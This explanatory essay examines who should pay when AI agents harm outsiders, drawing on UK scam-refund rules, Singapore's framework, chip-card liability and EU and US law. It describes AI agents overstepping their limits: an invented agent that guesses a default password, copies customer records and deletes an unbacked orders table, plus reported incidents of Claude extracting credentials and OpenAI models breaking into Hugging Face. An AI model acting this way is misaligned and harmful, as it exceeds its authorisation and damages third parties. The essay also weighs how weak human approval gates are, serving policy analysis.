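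The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no unaffected firms to compare and instead looked at whether firms with more to lose had improved more. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most, and some did not cut it at all. Firms with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved somewhat anyway, but the worst firms had received 25 to 40 times as much fraud relative to their payments as the best, and bad luck is unlikely to explain most of a gap that wide.

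Interviews also support this. One firm that had not belonged to the voluntary code told Frontier that the new liability was "the main driver behind the investment". After a review led by its chief executive, the firm began holding risky payments and monitoring incoming money more closely. It said its losses were about half what it had forecast. A second firm, which already refunded victims, said that without the new liability it would not have made major changes at that time to catch mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and move stolen money. Banks also had other motives, such as keeping customers' trust, and many said the rule sped up work they had already planned.

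An equal split thus seems to have worked better in Britain than in the example with one deployer and one recipient. One reason is that receiving banks went from bearing almost none of the losses to bearing half. Another may be that a large bank sends and receives millions of payments, so it can spread the cost of one monitoring system over all of them and reduce its losses as both sender and receiver.

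Frontier estimates that firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, so the fall in fraud brings a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Scams that victims had not yet reported might add £18 million to the benefit. But losses from international scams, which the scheme does not cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused all of that rise, the net result, including the extra £18 million, would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

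Frontier still thinks the true result is probably positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. But its total leaves out the cost of delaying honest payments, which the regulator had earlier put at £6 million to £25 million a year. Banks have a reason to stop too many payments if they pay for every fraud they miss but not for every honest payment they stop. Frontier found more delays, mainly for riskier payments, but no clear sign that people were using Faster Payments less.

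### Why do the banks say fraud is rising?

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that APP fraud rose in 2025. PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms* puts the increase at 19%. APP fraud losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, up 22% from a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

Much of the disagreement comes from how scams are dated. Frontier uses the date the victim paid, and UK Finance uses the date the bank closed the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many claims closed in 2025 were for scams that began before the rule existed. UK Finance also includes international payments and larger companies. When Frontier arranged its own data by claim date and left out investment scams, the two sets broadly agreed. UK Finance (2026) replied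 that the same delay makes counts by payment date incomplete, because the scams that take longest to report are not yet in the data.

But old investment scams can't easily explain all of the rise in 2026. The number of cases went up by 25%, and about 69% of them were purchase scams, in which a buyer pays for goods that never arrive. People usually discover these quickly. Frontier's data end in September 2025, and the number of scam payments had already begun to rise again that spring, mostly in small amounts. The rule probably reduced losses in its first year, but nobody yet knows how much of the reduction has lasted.

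Some fraud also moved to payments that the rule does not cover. International scams were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then nearly tripled to £60 million in 2025. Which?, a British consumer group, points to a sharp increase in transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the rule also excludes. Scams involving cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing before the rule. Agents can switch routes even faster, as Sage's did after the ban on unsolicited email.

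Online platforms and phone networks, where most scams begin, pay nothing under the British scheme. In the first half of 2026, 58% of APP fraud cases began on online platforms and 16% through phone networks, and each group accounted for a third of the losses. A platform that removes a fake advertisement can protect everyone who would have seen it, whereas banks have to stop each payment separately. That makes platforms strong candidates for the least-cost avoider in many cases. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) calls on Ofcom, the communications regulator, to put the toughest duties on the largest platforms. Banks would benefit from sharing the bill, but the figures support their argument.

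### How does Singapore decide who pays?

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect on 16 December 2024, includes phone companies among the companies that can be liable for losses. It covers phishing scams in which a criminal steals someone's login details and makes a payment the victim never authorised. It therefore leaves out the scams that Britain's scheme covers, in which victims send the money themselves.

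Companies pay only if they failed to carry out a listed duty. Banks must, among other things, delay high-risk actions for 12 hours after someone activates a new digital security token, alert customers to outgoing payments, and give them a way to freeze their accounts immediately. After a public consultation, the authorities added a duty to watch for fraud, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Phone companies must block text messages that contain known malicious links or falsely carry the name of a registered sender.

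Fintech News Singapore reports that the authorities assign the loss in a fixed order they call a "waterfall". A bank that failed in any of its duties bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company did not, the phone company bears it. If both met their duties, the customer receives nothing under the framework. Banks come first because they are the gatekeepers for money leaving an account, while phone companies play only a supporting role by carrying text messages, according to The Asian Banker.

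In theory this gives all three parties a reason to be careful, because each company can avoid liability by doing its duty and customers know they may bear the loss. The fixed order slightly weakens the incentive for phone companies, since one that fails in its duty pays nothing if the bank failed too. A more serious drawback is that companies gain nothing under the framework from precautions that are not on the list. If criminals find a method that the duties don't cover, customers bear the losses until the authorities update the duties.

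Britain's Payment Systems Regulator chose the opposite approach. In *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023), it said it would define the outcome and let firms decide how to achieve it. A British bank that invents a better way to spot scams keeps part of the saving, but it must refund victims even when it did everything anyone could reasonably expect.

Singapore's results are hard to compare with Britain's. In most scams reported to the Singaporean police, victims make the transfers themselves. The framework doesn't cover those scams, so changes in the national total depend mostly on fraud outside it.

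For agents, a list of duties would suit precautions that are easy to specify and verify, such as honouring an opt-out or keeping a log. It would suit human approval less well, because a person could approve every message without reading it and still satisfy a duty to have each one approved.

### What happened when shops had to accept chip cards?

The card industry found a precaution that is very easy to verify. Criminals can copy the magnetic stripe on a payment card, but a chip produces a different code for every purchase and is much harder to counterfeit. The chip protects a purchase only if the bank has put one in the card and the shop has a terminal that reads it, so neither gains much from adopting chips before the other does.

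In the United States, the bank that issued a card normally covered the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit copy in a shop. In October 2015 the big card networks moved that loss to whichever side lacked chip technology. If the card had a chip and the shop could read only magnetic stripes, the shop's side paid. If both sides or neither had the technology, the loss stayed with the card issuer.

Under the same rule, both sides would check in the example with one deployer and one recipient. If only the deployer skipped its check, it would save 200 but bear an expected loss of 500. If only the recipient skipped its check, it would bear an expected loss of 400, while checking would cost it at most 300, even if it bore all the remaining loss. Applying the rule only requires finding out whether each side had the equipment, not judging how careful it was.

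Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87% at shops that had upgraded to chip terminals. That figure excludes shops that had not upgraded and all other types of fraud. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) covers more. It reports that fraud with cards used in person fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while fraud in remote purchases, such as those online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Criminals switching methods can't explain the whole rise, because online shopping was growing anyway, but chips don't protect customers who type their card numbers into a website.

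The upgrade also cost some businesses much more than others. Replacing the card readers in fuel pumps was so expensive and slow that the networks postponed the change for petrol stations until April 2021.

Agents' signatures could work in a similar way. If a website checks signatures and a deployer's agent doesn't sign its requests, the deployer could bear the losses that a signature would have prevented. The website could bear them if the agent signs and the website doesn't check. This would help only with harm that comes from not knowing whose agent is acting.

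### Do people become careless when they expect a refund?

The main objection to refunding victims is that they will stop guarding against fraud, which economists call moral hazard. While Britain was planning its rule, EMA (2022), the trade body for electronic money firms, warned that customers would take less care over payments and that some would invent frauds to claim refunds. UK Finance (2022) proposed reducing each refund in proportion to the customer's negligence and splitting the rest between the two banks.

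Consumer groups replied that TSB, a British bank that already promised to refund fraud victims, had reported no noticeable increase in carelessness. They also feared that banks would use any weaker standard as an excuse to refuse claims. The regulator kept gross negligence as the test and added the £100 excess so that customers would still have something to lose. The excess matters most in small scams. It was about a seventh of the average purchase scam loss of about £690 in the first half of 2026, but would be only 0.5% of a £20,000 loss.

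The predicted surge in carelessness has not appeared. Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that banks rejected 3% of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, and 2% in the first quarter of 2026. Frontier found that banks rejected 0.2% of claims because the customer had taken part in the fraud.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Banks told Frontier that they find the exception hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims under it while others never used it, so the rejection rate depends heavily on the bank. The rate also doesn't capture customers who have become a little less careful without becoming grossly negligent. Some firms suspected that false claims had increased but couldn't prove it.

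In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers had heard of the refund policy, and only half of scam victims tried to get their money back. Refunds did not make many people reckless in the first year, but people can't become careless because of a guarantee they don't know about, so that year is a poor test of what will happen once everyone expects a refund. The growth in small purchase scams could be an early sign of carelessness, or criminals may have moved to payments that banks are less likely to question.

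There is also reason to expect the effect to stay small. Frontier cites a survey in which 85% of victims reported long-term effects, which can include shame and distress. Getting the money back doesn't remove these, so people have a reason to avoid scams even if they expect a full refund.

Most recipients of agents' actions would be in a similar position. The client whose only copy of some survey data disappears would rather have the data than the compensation, so would probably keep making backups. Recipients are more likely to be careless when money fully replaces the loss, as it does for a shop that sells ordinary goods. For those cases, Britain's combination of a small excess and an exception for gross negligence seems a reasonable starting point.

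### Why are agents harder than banks?

A British scam victim always knows whom to ask for a refund, because the victim's own bank pays first. That bank can then see from the payment record which other bank owes half. Both banks need a licence, follow the same payment system's rules and can nearly always pay. Scott Shambaugh, by contrast, had to publish an appeal to find out who was running the agent that had attacked him.

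A deployer with little money has little reason to fear liability. Suppose the expected loss of 1,000 is a one-in-ten chance of losing 10,000. If the deployer owns only 1,000, its expected payment is at most a tenth of that, or 100, so it will not spend 200 on a check. The rules that led both sides to act in the example would then not make the deployer check. *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (Payment Systems Regulator, 2024) explains that the regulator considered the risk of insolvency even for banks when it chose the £85,000 cap. Frontier found one firm whose refund costs had risen by the equivalent of 2.6% of its revenue.

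Fraud losses are also easy to measure, because the bank knows exactly how much money left the account. No one has a similar record of what Pike lost to an unwanted email, or what a town office loses to a month's backlog. Many of these losses are too small for anyone to claim, so a scheme that pays compensation only on request would give deployers little reason to prevent them. Per-message charges or fines might work better, but someone would have to set the amount.

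Some agents will come under financial rules. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, plans a framework for agents in finance that covers identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). PYMNTS's *FCA Warns Companies Against Unregulated Agentic Activity* (2026) reports that in November the regulator published guidance for technology companies whose agents may be providing financial services that need its approval. An agent that writes to strangers or proposes code changes would usually fall outside such rules.

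The receiving bank's role in payment fraud suggests a partial solution for those agents. A fraudster may be impossible to find or have no money left, but the bank that gave the fraudster an account is easy to find and able to pay. Many agents likewise depend on a company that rents them a server, a mail account or access to a model. If that company had to bear part of the loss, it would have a reason to find out who its customers are and cut off the harmful ones. It could do this without understanding each action, just as a receiving bank can notice a suspicious account without seeing the message that fooled the victim.

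Such a company might also refuse customers who look risky. British payment firms warned in 2022 that liability would lead them to withdraw accounts from people they judged likely to be defrauded or to act as money mules. Frontier found no clear evidence of serious harm to the market in the first year, but did not rule it out in the longer term. A hosting company earns only a few dollars a month from a small deployer, so even a slight chance of a large claim could make that customer not worth keeping. It also couldn't stop a deployer from running an open model on a computer at home.

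## Who should answer when an AI agent harms an outsider?

People harmed by an AI agent have to rely on laws that mostly predate agents. They have no dedicated scheme like the one in Britain that lets scam victims claim a refund.

Suppose a marketing agency asks an agent to compile a list of firms that sell catering equipment. The agent finds the login page of a small wholesaler's database, gets in by trying the software's default password, and copies the customer records. It also deletes a table of open orders that had no backup. An agency employee had approved the login, which appeared as one line of code among dozens of requests. The wholesaler loses $100,000 on investigators, letters to customers and cancelled orders.

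The example is invented, but it resembles an incident in which Claude extracted a real company's credentials and reached its database. Anthropic considers that incident its most serious, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

### What does European law offer the wholesaler?

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Neither article sets a minimum share of harmful actions that the overseers must catch.

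These duties would not apply to the agency. "High-risk" mainly covers listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. An agent that compiles sales leads falls into neither group. The duties are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Even then, someone harmed by a breach could complain to a regulator but would get no compensation under the Act.

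The new Product Liability Directive entitles victims to compensation from a manufacturer for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer took all reasonable care. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The victim must normally prove the defect and its link to the harm, but a court can presume either one if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

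Only individuals can claim, however, and only for certain losses, including injury, damage to property and the destruction of data not used for work. If a defect in an agent wiped a stranger's family photographs, the stranger could claim from the manufacturer. The wholesaler could not claim, because it is a company and its order records are business data. Rob Pike could not claim for an unwanted email either. The directive makes manufacturers liable, so a deployer that only uses an agent normally owes nothing under it.

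The wholesaler would therefore have to sue under national law, and would usually have to prove that someone was careless. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

EU data protection law also requires the wholesaler to secure its customers' personal data appropriately and, in most cases, to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it. A company that left the original password in place could face a fine, even though it was the victim.

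### Can a company blame the agent in California?

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. So the agency could not escape liability just because the agent guessed the password on its own.

The law does not make the agency automatically liable, so the wholesaler would still have to prove a claim such as negligence (a failure to take reasonable care). It may also have to argue that deleted records count as damaged property, because courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. A defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, that its conduct didn't cause it, or that someone else was at fault.

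Smaller harms are even harder to bring to court. A former Intel employee sent six mass emails to as many as 35,000 Intel staff, and Intel sued him for trespass to its computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court ruled against Intel because the emails had neither damaged the computers nor impaired how they worked. The court did not count the time staff spent on the emails. A recipient of polite, unwanted messages from an agent would face the same obstacle.

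Hacking law looks like a better fit for the wholesaler. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets a victim sue someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, obtains information from it and causes at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Intent would be hard to prove, because the agency wanted a list of businesses and did not ask for anyone's customer records. Only the employee who approved the login might have knowingly allowed it.

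### May a website refuse a customer's agent?

The leading case on agents and the CFAA, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerns an optional agent in Perplexity's web browser, Comet. The agent, called the Assistant, can find and buy products. Amazon had told Perplexity not to use agents in its store. In an October letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to send a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025.

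On 9 March 2026 the district court sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's site while the case continued. The judge relied on an earlier case in which Facebook won against Power Ventures, which had reached Facebook accounts with their owners' permission but against Facebook's wishes. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that the judge found "strong evidence" of a violation because Perplexity had continued after Amazon told it to stop. The customer's permission was therefore not enough. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

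On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the order. The Assistant sends screenshots of the customer's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the customer was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. It did not have to decide whether a customer's permission can override a website's refusal, because it found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers.

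The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary shoppers into criminals. EFF, the digital rights group, supported Perplexity and welcomed the ruling. It believes large companies use the CFAA to bully people who build helpful tools.

The ruling concerns only whether Amazon was likely to win under the CFAA and a similar California law, and the court wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result could be different for a more autonomous agent, or for one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. Developers therefore have a legal reason to route an agent's actions through the customer's computer, which makes the customer the legally relevant actor.

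On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep the Assistant out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then returned to the lower court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Evidence against Perplexity's account could matter a great deal because the ruling depended on how those servers work.

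A website can still refuse a customer's agent in other ways. The Ninth Circuit noted that its decision does not affect Amazon's power to set terms for its customers, and Amazon can block an agent by technical means. It blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, the day before it filed the amended complaint. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated the terms they had agreed to. Amazon argues that shopping agents should respect a shop's decision about whether to take part, as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's.

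Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. Ropes & Gray cite the dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that copied public profiles. The Ninth Circuit held that copying public data was not access "without authorization", but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. But a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. Amazon therefore has a contract claim against its customers, but the wholesaler doesn't have one against the agency because the two never had an agreement.

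Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman sees no easy answer. If websites could enforce every restriction in their terms, people might break the law just by visiting a site without checking whether they had permission. But websites need some power to refuse visitors to fend off attacks, and Amazon had made its wishes clear. Goldman also asks what happens to users if Perplexity is not responsible, since Amazon could try to sue them instead.

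### What followed the break-ins of 2026?

After the break-ins at Hugging Face and other companies, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was "currently assessing" their replies in early December and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Any fine would go to public budgets, not to the companies whose systems the agents entered.

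Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) describes two models in that attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The exemption fits the unreleased model better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol.

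The Commission could point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents acted on real companies' systems. The developers can reply that they meant to test in a closed environment. The Commission could also point out that the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks that arise from a model's development, which suggests that the duty begins before release. If the exemption covered accidents like these, a developer would have fewer obligations while testing a model with its safeguards removed than while selling it with them in place.

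The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, has a similar gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it, and to report certain events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a model hiding its actions from monitoring. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the reporting requirement applies only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the company would not have had to report it. The draft is dated 13 July, before anyone had publicly disclosed the attack.

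The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article by the news site Transformer. Under such a law, the wholesaler could claim from the company that trained the model even though the agency chose the task. The draft was not law as of 4 December 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

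### The case for making deployers pay

Strict liability would make the agency pay for the harm its agent caused, even if the agency had been careful. There is a precedent in employment law: if the agency had given the job to an intern who guessed the password, it would normally be liable for what the intern did in the course of the work. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue that a company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a person with software. They would judge an agent's actions by an objective standard of behaviour, so nobody would have to decide what the software intended.

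Strict liability is also simpler for the victim. The wholesaler would have to show that the agency's agent entered the database and caused the loss, but not what the agency should have done differently. The agency holds most of the records needed to prove carelessness.

The main objection to holding deployers strictly liable is that a deployer can do everything right and still not control the result. It cannot inspect the model's training, and an update from the developer may suddenly change how the agent behaves. Reid and colleagues add that some failures come from interactions between several organisations' agents, which no single organisation's controls can address. If two companies' agents together overload a third company's system, a court applying strict liability would still have to decide how much each deployer owes.

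### The case for charging developers

The developer is the only party that can change the model's behavior. If a model tends to try common passwords when it reaches a locked page, the developer could protect every outsider its customers' agents might reach by improving the training once. Developers also see incidents from many customers, while the agency may see only one incident. Most developers can also afford to pay for the harm.

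In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues that developers should be strictly liable for some harms from advanced AI because training and deploying such systems is abnormally dangerous. He is mainly concerned with disasters too large for any company to compensate. To give developers a reason to prevent them, he proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophic. A case where an agent breaks into a wholesaler's database might qualify if the same behaviour could have reached a hospital or a power station.

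But a developer doesn't know what each customer will ask for or which databases a customer may enter. If it had to pay for every mistake, it would raise prices for everyone, so careful customers would subsidise careless ones. It might also disable useful functions, such as those that companies use to test the security of their own systems. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't monitor or correct the copies.

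The developer's share is easier to justify when the developer removed the safeguards, as in the 2026 tests, where the developers were also the deployers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* concludes that "Whoever removes known safety measures owns what happens next." By the same reasoning, if the agency had switched off the developer's automated reviewer, the agency should bear more of the loss.

### Should carelessness decide?

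Under a negligence rule, the agency and the developer pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. A company that limits its agents, tests its approvers and still suffers a freak accident owes nothing. Supporters can argue that the rule encourages good practice without discouraging useful work, and that courts can adapt the standard as the technology changes.

Nobody yet knows exactly what reasonable care requires of a company that runs agents. A court would have to ask what access the agent needed, what warnings the company had and which checks similar companies use. If an expert costs $50,000, a wholesaler who lost $100,000 has little reason to start a case it may lose, and someone who lost $2,000 has none. When nobody was careless, the outsider bears the whole loss even though the company benefited from the agent's work.

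The wholesaler was also careless to leave a default password in place, since changing it takes a few minutes. Criminals scan the internet for default passwords, so the database was in danger before any agent found it. If recipients always got full compensation, some would put off even easy precautions.

But weak security doesn't entitle anyone to enter a system, and a strict duty on recipients would burden small organisations most. A fair duty would have to be short and easy to check, such as a requirement to change default passwords, install security updates and keep a backup. It could demand more of a bank than of a wholesaler with six employees. Failing to meet the duty could reduce a recipient's compensation instead of cancelling it, so that an agent's deployer still has a reason to keep the agent out of badly protected systems.

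### What if the deployer can't pay or nobody can find it?

Someone first has to find out whose agent it was, and in the 2026 break-ins the developers held most of the evidence. Lowenstein Sandler advises a company to ask for contracts that require AI providers and testing firms to report incidents that affect it. The wholesaler has no contract with any of these providers or firms, so only a legal duty to notify victims would help it.

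If the agency is known but has no money, the wholesaler's recovery depends on whether it can collect the agency's share from someone else. California allows this for financial losses. The victim can generally collect the defendants' combined share from any one of them, and the one that pays can then try to recover the excess from the others. This protects victims, but it can make a developer with a small share of the fault pay most of the damages.

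Insurance could also cover losses that an agency can't afford to pay. Suppose an agency has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is $100 a year, and an insurer might charge $150 to cover that and its own costs. If the agency has only $10,000 in assets, it would expect to pay at most $10 a year without insurance, so it has little reason to buy cover voluntarily. Many countries make drivers buy insurance for a similar reason, and lawmakers could require it for agents that can spend money or log in to other people's systems.

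An insurer that checks the deployers it covers could also improve their behaviour. It might charge less if an agent has narrow permissions, or if approvers regularly catch planted errors. Without such checks, insurance could make deployers less careful, because the insurer would pay for the harm.

Agents are harder to insure than drivers in one respect, because thousands of agents may run on the same model and could fail together, while drivers mostly crash independently. If a faulty update led all 2,000 agents to cause a $100,000 loss each in the same week, claims would total $200 million, but the insurer would have collected only $300,000 in premiums. Some insurers are already cautious. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts insurance forms, to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies.

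Britain's treatment of hit-and-run accidents offers a model for compensating people harmed by agents that nobody can trace. The Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, funded by a levy on motor insurers. A similar fund for agents could collect a levy from developers and hosting companies. It would have to require strong evidence that an agent had caused the loss, because otherwise people could blame an unknown agent for any damage, such as a broken database.

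### Is the approver to blame?

The agency could blame the employee who clicked "allow". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for a failure in an automated system can fall on the person closest to it, even if that person had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the person takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it.

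One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, but the designers had given them a misleading display.

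A later case shows how the law can treat such a person. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. American investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention but also criticised Uber for not doing enough to prevent complacency among its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

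Operators in moral crumple zones can still be at fault, and Vasquez had a clear duty to watch the road. The agency's employee has a better excuse, because the request was a single line of code that did not show that the database belonged to a stranger, and the employee had already approved dozens of harmless requests. The agency decided how many requests to send, what they would display and how much time the employee had.

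When an employee makes an honest mistake at work, the employer usually pays the victim, so the employee is more likely to be fired than to owe $100,000. A freelancer who runs an agent is more exposed, because they both deploy it and approve its actions. If the developer's terms make users responsible for everything they approve, the freelancer may have to pay for the whole loss. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the Amazon case also supports holding the user responsible in hacking claims, since it treats the user as the one who acts.

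### Should a recorded approval reduce liability?

Deployers can argue that paying someone to approve an agent's actions should count in a company's favor when the agent harms an outsider, because the company has taken more care than one that lets its agent run freely. If the law ignored this, some companies might stop requiring approval.

A typical approval step may prevent little harm. Suppose agents attempt 100 dangerous actions that would each cause a $10,000 loss, or $1 million altogether. Approvers who refuse 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, prevent $136,000 of harm and let through $864,000. If a recorded approval halved the deployer's liability, the deployer and the victims would each bear $432,000. Without the approval step, the deployer would have owed the full $1 million. The step would therefore cut the deployer's bill by $568,000 while preventing only $136,000 of harm.

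A recorded approval should therefore not reduce the deployer's liability by itself. Under strict liability, the deployer already avoids paying for any harm its approvers prevent. Under negligence, a court could give credit for evidence that the approval process works, such as how many planted errors the approvers catch, how many requests each person handles and what they see before deciding. Catching 80% of errors similar to the one that caused the loss would be good evidence of care, while a log of 10,000 approvals with a median time of two seconds would suggest neglect.

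A deployer that tests its approvers may produce evidence against itself, which gives it a reason not to test. Courts could counter this by treating a failure to test as a sign of carelessness, and by giving credit to deployers that had found a weakness and were fixing it when the harm occurred.

### How would each rule divide the wholesaler's loss?

This example assumes that a court comparing fault would assign 50% to the agency for giving the agent broad access behind a weak approval gate; 30% to the developer, which knew that the model sometimes guessed passwords; and 20% to the wholesaler. The last column shows what the wholesaler would lose if the agency could pay only $10,000 and the developer paid only its own share.

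| Rule | Agency owes | Developer owes | Wholesaler bears | Wholesaler bears if the agency has $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency is strictly liable | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $90,000 |
| The agency is strictly liable, minus the wholesaler's share of fault | $80,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $90,000 |
| The agency and developer each pay half | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Negligence, and the court finds all three careless | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
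| Negligence, and the wholesaler can't prove that the others were careless | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| A recipient without basic security loses its claim | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

On paper, strict liability for the agency and an equal split are tied as the most generous rules for the wholesaler, but strict liability gives it almost nothing if the agency is broke. In that case, making the developer share the loss helps the wholesaler much more than waiving its 20% share. California's rule on joint liability would help further. If the court found all three careless, the developer would have to cover the $40,000 that the agency couldn't pay, and the wholesaler would bear only its own $20,000.

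Under negligence, the wholesaler loses between $20,000 and $100,000, depending on what it can prove, and most of the proof is in other companies' logs. A rule that required a deployer to hand over its logs after an incident, or presumed it careless if it had kept none, could therefore reduce the wholesaler's loss by up to $80,000 without changing anyone's duty of care.

If the password barred the claim completely, the party least at fault would bear the entire loss. Reducing the claim by 20% still costs the wholesaler $20,000, which far outweighs the few minutes of work it would have taken to change the password.
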